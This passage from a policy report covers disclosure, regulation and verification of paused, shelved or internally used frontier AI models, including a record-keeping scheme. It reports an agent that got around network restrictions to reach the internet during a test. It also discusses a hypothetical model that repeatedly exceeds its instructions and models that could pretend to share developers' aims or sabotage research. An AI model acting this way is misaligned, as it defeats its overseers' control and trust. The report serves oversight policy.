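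New York's text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use assessments under section 1421 from freedom-of-information requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's equivalent provision cites the correct section. New York's act separately calls for confidential submission, so a court would most likely keep the summaries secret anyway.

New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026), reported that developers must register from November, presumably so that their statements are in place when the act takes effect. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years,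 or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes ownership. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The office will publish a list of registered developers, but the list won't include their models because the statute doesn't require companies to name any in the statement. This limits the list's value, since only a handful of companies are likely to meet both thresholds and most of them are already well known, while regulators lack information about the models those companies keep internal.

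Section 1429 could do more for status disclosure than registration does. It allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. New York could try to use this power to make developers report when they shelve a model or resume work on it, without a new law.

### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with no House amendments.

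Most of the act repeats the Californian and New York rules, including the internal-use summaries, whistleblower protections and a 72-hour deadline for incidents. Its new element is the annual audit. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the process runs as follows:

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company hires an auditor with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
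2. The company gives the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies.
3. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls and explains the method.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the state.

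The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. An auditor could therefore compare a confidential summary with the assessment behind it. No agency in the three states has an express right to do this, so the audit would strengthen oversight of internal models.

The auditor checks compliance with the act and with the company's own framework, so a company whose framework allows wide use of a shelved model could receive a clean report. The auditor's access to "materials" may not include being able to run the model. The act sets a deadline for publishing the report but none for finishing the audit, so the first results may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

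A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum fines as in New York. From January 2027, companies covered by the act must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. The statement must include much the same information as New York's, and it doesn't have to name the company's models either.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers of the four regimes, but they mostly concern models on the market. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the model's training data.

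The act places additional duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of knowing that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission may receive notice long before release. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

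The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Restriction, withdrawal and recall would end customers' access but wouldn't by themselves stop a company's staff from using the model.

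The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the detail. It is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it by other means. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 cover its contents:

- a description of the model, its versions and their safeguards, and how the company uses it, including to develop or oversee other models;
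- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail;
- a record of the risk assessment and the safeguards;
- reports from outside evaluators;
- any material change that the model makes to the wider risks.

This comes much closer to a status disclosure than anything in the American laws. For example, it covers the conditions for changing the decision, which most of the 2026 pause announcements left out.

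Measure 7.6 requires providers to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Measure 7.7 allows them to delay a full report by up to 15 business days if they send an interim one first. The reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

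Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Kwon and Casper note that incident reporting covers the model's entire lifecycle, so a signatory may have to report an incident involving a model it never releases. The cybersecurity category is broader than California's because a breach counts even if nobody is injured.

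| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Model duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general for incidents | AI Office |
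| Internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | None |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside check | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Annual audit | The Commission may evaluate models |
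| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Do the laws cover models that only staff use?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper reviewed the Californian, New York and European rules, along with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, but neither defines "extensively", so it is unclear when experiments with a model become internal use that the company must review under its framework. The threshold could depend on the number of users, the length of time or how far the company relies on the results. The federal bill, as introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as access "outside the custody of the developer". Its ban on non-compliant deployment therefore couldn't apply to a model that never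 left the company, though the developer might still have to hand over code and weights on request.

In Europe, the dispute depends on a few definitions in the AI Act. Kwon and Casper see a conflict between Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Article 3(11), under which "putting into service" includes a company's "own use". The conflict is real for AI systems but less relevant to the underlying models, because Article 3(11) refers only to systems, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

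Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, suggests that the duties shouldn't apply to a model its provider uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps engineers explore research ideas probably fits this description. One that writes and reviews most of the code for a commercial chatbot might not, since the company would struggle to provide the chatbot without it. Until the Commission or a court decides such a case, a developer can reasonably argue that the act doesn't apply.

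The second gap is timing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be considerably more capable, but if the company judges each change immaterial, it needn't disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. Under the Code, events as well as dates trigger updates, which is better in principle, but the company still decides whether its earlier safety case has failed.

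The third gap is that regulators know only what companies tell them, since outsiders don't scrutinize internal use as they do a released model. The federal bill would let officials demand weights and training data, but they would first have to know there was something to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and medicine, where companies submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

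The third gap seems the most serious. An agency could quickly write guidance on what "extensively" means, and legislators could easily shorten the reporting intervals, but neither change would help much if nobody could check the reports. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in the Californian or New York laws. Illinois passed its audit requirement after they wrote. It addresses part of their criticism, but an annual audit can't keep up with a model that changes daily.

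They also acknowledge why legislators left the gaps. Staff who use a model for research are also testing it, so a rule that covers all internal use could burden ordinary experiments. Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. Both are good reasons to keep the details of internal use out of public reports, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a model is in use.

### A shelved model that staff still use

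Suppose Heron's developer finishes the model after all. Training uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. It also sells older models in Europe and has signed the Code. On 17 January 2028, 400 engineers across the three offices start using Heron to write code. On 3 March the company cancels the public release because Heron keeps exceeding its instructions in tests. The company announces nothing, and the engineers keep using the model. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been in a similar position after September 2026, though OpenAI hasn't said whether staff kept using it.

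The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report in any of the three states, because it hasn't deployed Heron. It must still follow its framework, which has to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively. Heron's 400 daily users would make it hard for the company to argue that the use wasn't extensive. Heron's behaviour in the tests is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was harmed and exceeding instructions isn't the same as deceiving the developer.

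That leaves the quarterly summaries. If the company sends them on the 15th of January, April, July and October, the first one that could mention Heron arrives on 15 April. By then the engineers have used the model for 89 days, and 43 days have passed since the company cancelled the release. In the summary, the company might report only that it assessed its internal models and found the catastrophic risk to be low. If that accurately summarised the assessment, it would satisfy the wording of the statutes without mentioning Heron or the cancelled release.

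The Commission may have known about Heron for longer. If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it should have notified the Commission around the time training passed 10²⁵ operations, probably in 2027. But the AI Act sets no deadline for reporting that it won't release the model. The company doesn't have to submit a Model Report either, because that duty begins when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, European regulators mainly see the company's framework, which describes its processes in general terms.

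| Regime | What the developer must file | What the regulator would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | That the company assessed internal risks; possibly not which models it used | Nothing about Heron |
| New York | The same summary, plus the company's disclosure statement | The same, plus the company's owners and contacts | That the company has registered |
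| Illinois | The same summary and a similar statement, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus any breaches the auditor found | The redacted audit report, which may not name Heron |
| European Union | Notice of a model with systemic risk, if the company planned to sell it there | That the model existed or was in training; possibly not its later status | Probably nothing about Heron |

If the company gave Heron to a single outside firm for ordinary work, however, that would count as deployment under all three state laws, and the company would have to publish a transparency report by the day the firm got access. If the firm was in the EU, the company would probably also have to send the AI Office a Model Report. The company would not have to publish a transparency report in any of the three states if it gave the same firm access primarily to evaluate Heron.

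The company could also train a smaller model to imitate Heron and sell that one. If the training counted as fine-tuning an existing frontier model, or itself used more than 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to publish a transparency report on the smaller model. None of the state laws expressly requires that report to mention Heron or the 400 engineers still using it.

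## What a status disclosure should contain

The American state laws make large developers summarise the risks of internal use but let them decide what the summaries contain. Two groups of researchers have proposed what to include. Charnock and colleagues list questions a developer should answer about the models its own staff use. Delaney and colleagues, writing in April 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain how a developer should argue that such a model is safe enough to use. Both proposals mainly address models in active use, so they need additions to cover models a company has paused, shelved or retired.

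### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories:

| Category | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research; the share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models; where their abilities differ from those of public models |
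| Usage | The kinds of task they do; whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

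Some of the answers matter because outsiders can infer other facts from them. If an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, it has probably had much of the same safety training. If a company moves computing power and staff towards internal use, it may be automating more of its research.

The question about access comes closest to a status disclosure. It asks for the approximate number of employees who can use the model, their seniority, and any restrictions by tier. From the answer, outsiders could judge the risk from insiders and how few people control a powerful system. But the question covers only employees, so the count would leave out Heron's automated code reviewer, even if it sent Heron more requests than all 400 engineers together.

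Charnock and colleagues accept that fifteen answers may be too many at first, so they pick four that they think offer a lot of benefit for little cost or risk:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
3. Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what method?

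Companies already have to prepare some of these answers for regulators or under their own safety policies. The fourth answer would add the most, because an error or deliberate sabotage in training code that no expert has read could carry over into the next model. The researchers suggest that companies could later also report figures on the defects reviewers find, perhaps only to regulators, since the figures could expose gaps in oversight.

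Suppose Heron's developer answers these four questions after cancelling the model's release. It says that it watches for attempts to exceed instructions and ends the session when it sees one. It also says that Heron is much better than the company's public models at finding software flaws, that a second model checks Heron's output, and that human experts review 30% of changes to the training pipeline. This is valuable information, and more than any of the three states would make public. But a reader wouldn't know that the company had cancelled the release or that 400 engineers were using the model, because the access question isn't one of the four.

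### Dates matter more once a model has stopped

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, how long each has lasted, and how long the models' tasks are. They ranked all three lower than questions about what the models do, how independently they do it, and how the company monitors them.

That ranking is right for models in daily use. A model that has written unreviewed training code for a week is more worrying than one that has summarised meetings for a year. The ranking works badly for paused models, because outsiders mainly need to know whether a supposedly idle model is in fact idle, since when, and whether it has started again. A company can answer these questions by publishing dates, which takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about its methods.

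A status disclosure should name each important model and date every change in its status. These dates are more useful than the number of active deployments, because a company may have dozens of short-lived variants of one model and could count them as one deployment or as thirty.

### How often to report, and the burden of reporting

A developer could report on its internal models in the system card of each released model or in a separate periodic document. Charnock and colleagues prefer the periodic document, because internal use unrelated to a particular release might otherwise go unreported. This is especially important for shelved models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which may never get a system card.

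They propose a report every 90 days or whenever the company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. A 90-day schedule alone could miss a pause as short as OpenAI's in September. Under the second condition, OpenAI would presumably have reported both the pause and the restart, since stopping or resuming most internal use of its best models is clearly a significant change. The researchers leave the exact meaning of "significant" to future work, specifying only that new uses for privileged tasks should count, even if the company thinks its existing safety argument covers them.

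Companies can fairly object to the paperwork, since internal models change constantly and staff who write reports about safeguards have less time to improve them. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. After that, it can reuse test results and the summaries it already prepares for California and New York. A company needs an inventory anyway, because it can't reliably pause a model without knowing which teams are running copies. A status disclosure also takes less work than most of what the researchers propose because it requires no new tests.

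This reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much staff time and money disclosure would take. Charnock and colleagues leave both out of their analysis, and they acknowledge that frequent reports could tempt companies to rush them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms could also produce many short pauses. A workable compromise would be for companies to report individually any pause that lasts more than a day or affects their most capable models, and to publish only a count of the others.

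### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want each developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model internally is acceptably safe. They are concerned about two threats, a model that causes harm on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with one. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack, or copy the weights to somewhere the developer doesn't control. For each threat, the developer should consider means, motive and opportunity.

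| | A model that misbehaves | An insider who misuses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could it do serious damage and conceal it? Evidence includes scores on programming and hacking tests. | Does the model help a person cause more harm than public tools would? Evidence includes experiments comparing the two. |
| Motive | Would it try? Evidence includes tests in which the model appears to be unmonitored, and its past misbehaviour. | Would anyone try? Evidence includes background checks and records of security violations. |
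| Opportunity | Could it act undetected? Evidence includes its permissions and the results of attempts to defeat the monitoring. | Could a person act undetected? Evidence includes access counts, logs and rules requiring joint approval. |

The researchers expect arguments about means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. In the long run, motive may matter most, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

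If a company stops running a model, the model has no opportunity to misbehave, but its means and motive will be the same when it restarts unless the company has retrained it. If the company stops only the training, staff may keep using the model, which leaves its opportunity unchanged. A dishonest employee can steal the weights even when the model isn't running, so a pause announcement that doesn't mention the weights leaves out much of the risk from insiders.

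It would help to include the access counts that Delaney and colleagues propose, which give separate approximate numbers of employees and contractors who can send a model requests, fine-tune it, or reach its weights. The last group should include anyone with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies should also count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Including contractors is sensible because roughly 50,000 of them used Anthropic's models without biological-weapons filters.

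Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the information about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from the report on model misbehaviour, which is more suitable for a public summary. An employee planning a theft could learn a lot from a description of how the company vets staff, grants access and monitors use. For the same reason, companies rarely publish reports on attempts to break into their own systems. They add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI model could read the published report, which is a less familiar but fair reason for redaction.

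### Where the safety case misses a change of status

Under Delaney and colleagues' proposal, a company must report on an internal system only if the system poses a higher risk than anything the company has released. This could be because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or had unusual training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If something undermines the safety case, the company has 14 days to send the regulator an update. Otherwise it reports every three months, and it can largely repeat the previous report if little has changed.

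OpenAI's September incident fits the 14-day rule closely because it undermined the company's safety case for the model. An update would have been due by 4 October, 14 days after the incident, but OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The regulator might therefore have received the explanation three days after the restart. Fourteen days is a short time to prepare a full safety case, but a notice that a model has stopped or started should be due sooner.

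A pause might not trigger an update, because it lowers the risk and so doesn't undermine the safety case. Neither does a restart with better safeguards. A shelved model can also drop out of the reports when its developer releases something at least as risky. This could have happened to GPT-6.1 Astra on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. These rules make sense for focusing on the greatest danger, but they are poorly suited to tracking individual models.

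Delaney and colleagues judge acceptable risk by whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. By this standard, a model could become acceptable without changing, because a competitor released one like it. A company that restarts a model should therefore state whether it has fixed the original problem or now considers the problem less important because others have released similar models.

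### What companies publish now

Developers have become better at describing how customers use their models, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The organisation reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It compared the leaders in each practice with the rest of the field:

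| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | "Limited" in one summary table, "moderate" in another |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are broad judgements of how much companies publish, not of whether it is accurate. None of the four practices covers whether a model is running, paused or in internal use. But Partnership on AI found that companies that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. A company that can do this for its customers can surely estimate how many of its own employees use an unreleased model.

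The report also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The confidential summaries under the state laws are one example of private disclosure. Companies report environmental effects in different ways, which Partnership on AI cites as a reason to adopt common standards. They also use "paused" and "retired" in different ways, which is a reason to standardise those terms too.

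### A status record

This report combines the two proposals into the record below and adds items to fill gaps in the 2026 announcements. No developer or regulator has adopted it. The right-hand column applies it to OpenAI's wider September pause, using information public by late November. Blank cells mark items with no public answer.

| Field | What the entry should contain | OpenAI's September pause |
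|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A product name or stable label, and the saved version | OpenAI's "most capable models", without names |
| Activity stopped | Training, evaluation, internal use, customer access or release | Training, evaluation and inference with tools |
| Activities continuing | Everything important that people might wrongly assume has stopped | Red-teaming by AI agents, on unnamed models |
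| Start date | The day the status changed and the day it became public | Between 20 and 25 September; public on 25 September |
| Reason | Safety, security, hardware, law or business, with a short explanation | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September |
| Access tiers | Who can still use the model, including automated systems, with approximate numbers | |
| Custody of weights | Whether the company keeps, has deleted or has published them, and who can copy them | |
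| Derivatives in use | Fine-tuned or distilled versions that are still running | |
| Condition for resumption | A test, repair, date or decision that would end the pause | Confirm that the gap is closed, then do more red-teaming |
| Decision-maker | The person or body that can end the pause | |
| Outside confirmation | Who checked the entry, what they checked and what they could publish | |
| Next update | A date, even if nothing has changed by then | |

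Half the cells are blank, and three of the others are incomplete. OpenAI explained the reason for the pause well, and more candidly than most companies would. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it said the agent had been looking for obscure information in an offline search test and had got around the network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. It also said that an automatic safety switch failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

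For the entry on continuing activities, OpenAI hasn't said which models it used to test its defences during the pause. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments during that time. Agents need tools to attack software, and OpenAI had paused tool use for its most capable models. It may have used weaker models or made an exception. An exception would have been sensible, since a weak attacker is a poor test of the defences, but it would mean that some of the strongest models were running during the pause.

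OpenAI had handled this field better a month earlier. Its newsletter *pacing our model development* described the August pause as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". With a similar sentence in September, customers would have known whether their own use of the models was affected.

The last field would have made the most difference. If OpenAI had promised an update on 2 October, the public would have learned of the restart after one day instead of 22. Journalists could also have checked their reports against a dated record, which might have prevented the report on NDTV that put the incident on 2 September. The record could have listed separate dates for when OpenAI stopped the affected run and when it stopped everything else.

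METR and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October, but it doesn't fill the outside confirmation field. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, two months before the pause, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information, so an entry in this field should include the terms of the review along with the reviewer's name.

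Treating every blank field as concealment would be unfair, because a company that stops work in an emergency may need days to find all of a model's derivatives. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they omit from a risk report, because readers can't otherwise distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight. The same rule would work for status disclosures if companies marked each empty field "not yet known", "withheld" or "not applicable".

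### Which facts should be public

Most of the record can be public immediately, because it concerns what a company has stopped and says nothing about how its technology works.

| Audience | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public at once | Model name or label; activities stopped and continuing; dates; general reason; tiers with rounded numbers; whether the company still has the weights; whether any derivatives are running; condition for resumption; role of the decision-maker; outside confirmation; next update |
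| Public after a delay | Details of flaws that still need repair; the identity of an unannounced model; the names of unannounced derivatives |
| Regulators only | Exact numbers in each tier; the rules for granting access; who can copy the weights and how the company protects them; a full list of internal derivatives |

Publishing rounded access counts goes further than Delaney and colleagues, who would put the counts in the confidential annex. But a thief would learn almost nothing from a figure like "several hundred staff", while everyone else could use it to distinguish routine use from a small test with ten people.

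Each delayed fact needs a date or event that ends the delay. For a software flaw, this would normally be the release of a fix, as with the flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli. Some details may never be made public. According to NDTV Profit, Sam Altman wrote in September that OpenAI would be as transparent as it could, but that other companies would decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities its agents found in their systems. That is fair, but it doesn't justify withholding the fact that a model has stopped or restarted.

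### What competitors would learn

Even the public fields of a disclosure could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a new pretraining run, which a rival might learn about well before the model's release. They propose giving sensitive facts to regulators or trusted reviewers and publishing summaries, in some cases after a short delay. This approach suits pauses well because a company can announce that it has stopped using a model with tools without describing the tools.

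A company that wants to hide an unannounced model's identity can use a label, as Anthropic did with Model 2. It has to use the same label in every record, and it should link the label to the product name if it later releases the model. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model that caused concern in March is the one on sale in September.

Even a notice limited to labels and summaries can harm the company if it is published during a pause. A rival that knows a flagship model's training has stopped can bring forward its own launch or approach the company's customers. If the company waited until this no longer mattered, nobody would hear of a short pause until it was over. The company that publishes bears the whole commercial cost, which is a good reason to impose the same duty on all large developers.

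Private disclosure also has commercial risks. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Contracts and supervised access reduce this risk, but evaluators who change jobs will still remember what they saw.

### Would disclosure speed up the race?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might speed up its research if it learned that a rival was devoting much more computing power to internal AI work. They consider the danger small because disclosure would also improve outside oversight. That answer is weak, since better oversight of one company doesn't stop another from trying to overtake it. More practically, they suggest giving figures on computing power only to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality. The status record follows this advice and omits these figures,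 as well as test scores.

News of a pause could also encourage other companies to slow down. A company that is willing to slow down only if others do needs to know when they have. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by the time of the September pause.

However, a public notice may encourage rivals who don't want to slow down. Condon also reported President Trump saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he intended to keep it there. People who think this way could see an American pause as a loss and a foreign one as an opportunity. Restart notices could add to the pressure, since competitors would learn from them that the company had resumed work. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger,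 but it would probably depend on how many companies published records and whether they trusted each other's.

### A target list for thieves

A list of idle dangerous models that showed where their weights are stored and who can copy them would be very useful to a thief. The record therefore discloses access rules and custody details only to regulators. Delaney and colleagues also argue that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than those of a model on sale, and possibly harder. Foreign intelligence services can guess without a status record that OpenAI and Anthropic have valuable unreleased models.

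This reply is less convincing when a developer has just described the model as exceptionally good at hacking, because that description could make its weights a much more attractive target even if their location isn't disclosed. Delaney and colleagues note that leading developers admit they can't yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Collecting custody details from every company would also make the regulator worth attacking. Regulators could reduce that danger by inspecting the most sensitive details on the company's premises and keeping only a record of the inspection.

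### A reason not to pause, or not to look

Disclosure could also make companies less careful. A manager who knows that a pause will create a public record and prompt questions from customers, and perhaps from a senator, may decide to fix the problem while training continues or describe the pause as routine maintenance. Pausing is already expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that raising the security of its research environments had brought great cost and delays.

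The best remedy is to require a record for every highly capable model, whether or not it is paused. A company that paused Heron would then change a few entries in an existing record, and one that kept it running would have to publish that too. A public record can also help a company. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and a dated record of a pause would be some of the best evidence it could offer that the promise is sincere.

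A universal record gives companies less reason to avoid pauses, but it may not make them look harder for problems. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might have to disclose what they find. They suggest that outside reviewers agree to keep some findings confidential. This would probably make companies more open with reviewers but would also remove much of the public pressure to fix what the reviewers found.

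Delaney and colleagues ask companies to explain omissions, which would help somewhat because a company would have to justify skipping a standard test. But this works only for tests that people already expect. A company that decides not to investigate a new kind of misbehaviour has nothing to report and no obvious omission to explain.

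## Records and tests that can confirm a model's status

An outside reviewer can confirm that Heron is running by sending it a new question and checking that the answer came from Heron. To confirm that no copy is running, the reviewer has to know about every computer that could hold one, including rented machines and data centres the company hasn't mentioned. Most of the statements that mattered in 2026, such as "we have paused training" or "staff can't use the model", are similarly hard to confirm because they claim that something isn't happening.

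The question has to be new because an old answer, like OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, shows only that the model ran at some point.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector must check that a company's computers did what the company declared, that they did nothing else, and that there are no other large clusters. A company that wanted to mislead would exploit the weakest check, so a perfect account of one data centre is of little use if nobody has looked for a second. The paper considers thousands of AI chips running for months. A model used by a few hundred engineers may need far fewer chips, which would make it harder to confirm that the model is not running.

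### Evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is not in training | Job logs whose fingerprint an outsider holds; an account of nearly all accelerator-hours; power readings | Training on hardware the reviewer doesn't know about |
| Nobody is using Heron | The same logs and accounts, with almost no unexplained time | A few copies in the unexplained time or on other hardware |
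| Only certain people can use Heron | Access logs; signed reports from servers about the software they run | Access through another copy or a shared account |
| Wren is retired from the API | Failed requests; tests of whichever model answers instead | Use by staff or through other products |
| The company has kept Wren's weights | A fingerprint, published at retirement, that still matches the stored file | Who else has a copy, and whether anyone runs it |

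Confirming that the company has deleted Wren's weights would be at least as hard as confirming that nobody uses them. A copy of the weights fits on a few drives, so it is easier to hide than a cluster of accelerators, which needs a building and a lot of electricity.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Suppose Heron's developer logs every job that uses the model. Someone could later edit an entry, perhaps to change the date of a restart. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one.

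1. The company writes its first entry, "3 March, 14:02: Heron training stopped", and computes the fingerprint h(1).
2. After the second entry it computes h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2), which depends on both entries.
3. It continues in the same way, so that h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).
4. At regular intervals it gives the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company.

If the company later changes entry 2, h(2) and every fingerprint after it also change. The company could recompute the whole chain to make it consistent again, but the result would no longer match the fingerprint held outside the company. Without step 4, the chain gives little protection against the company itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, a log service whose integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon and so don't help a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

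To check an old entry against the latest fingerprint, a reviewer would have to recompute every later link. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. The company hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until one remains, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level, and the reviewer recomputes the root. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so the proof consists of 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a 3 KB proof. Another kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without removing or changing anything.

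Hash chains and Merkle trees are mature technologies. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates websites use to identify themselves, has applied Merkle trees to billions of certificates.

A developer could publish the root every day and keep the entries private until it was safe to release them. If OpenAI had done this on 1 October, then on 23 October it could have revealed the entry for its restart and proved that the entry existed by 1 October. The public would not have learned of the restart any sooner, but could have verified the date without having to trust OpenAI.

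A log of this kind shows only that nobody has altered the recorded entries since an outsider received the fingerprint. It doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the company recorded every run. Even a flawless hash chain would not have helped in the case of Anthropic's contractors, because their access without biological-weapons filters was not logged.

### Fingerprints of the weights

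A company can also publish a hash of a model's weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the company can't later pass off a different file as the same model. In a status disclosure, the hash would identify the exact saved version, even for a model known only by a label such as "Model 2".

A commitment doesn't help to find a model's derivatives, because one more step of training produces an entirely different fingerprint, with no sign that the two models are related. The company would have to commit to each derivative separately.

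Cryptographic commitments would work well for checking Anthropic's pledge to preserve its models. If the company published a hash of a model's file when it retired the model, a reviewer could hash the stored file years later and check that the two match. If the published hash were the root of a Merkle tree, the reviewer could check a random sample of the file's blocks instead of the whole file. If 1% of the blocks were missing or damaged, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

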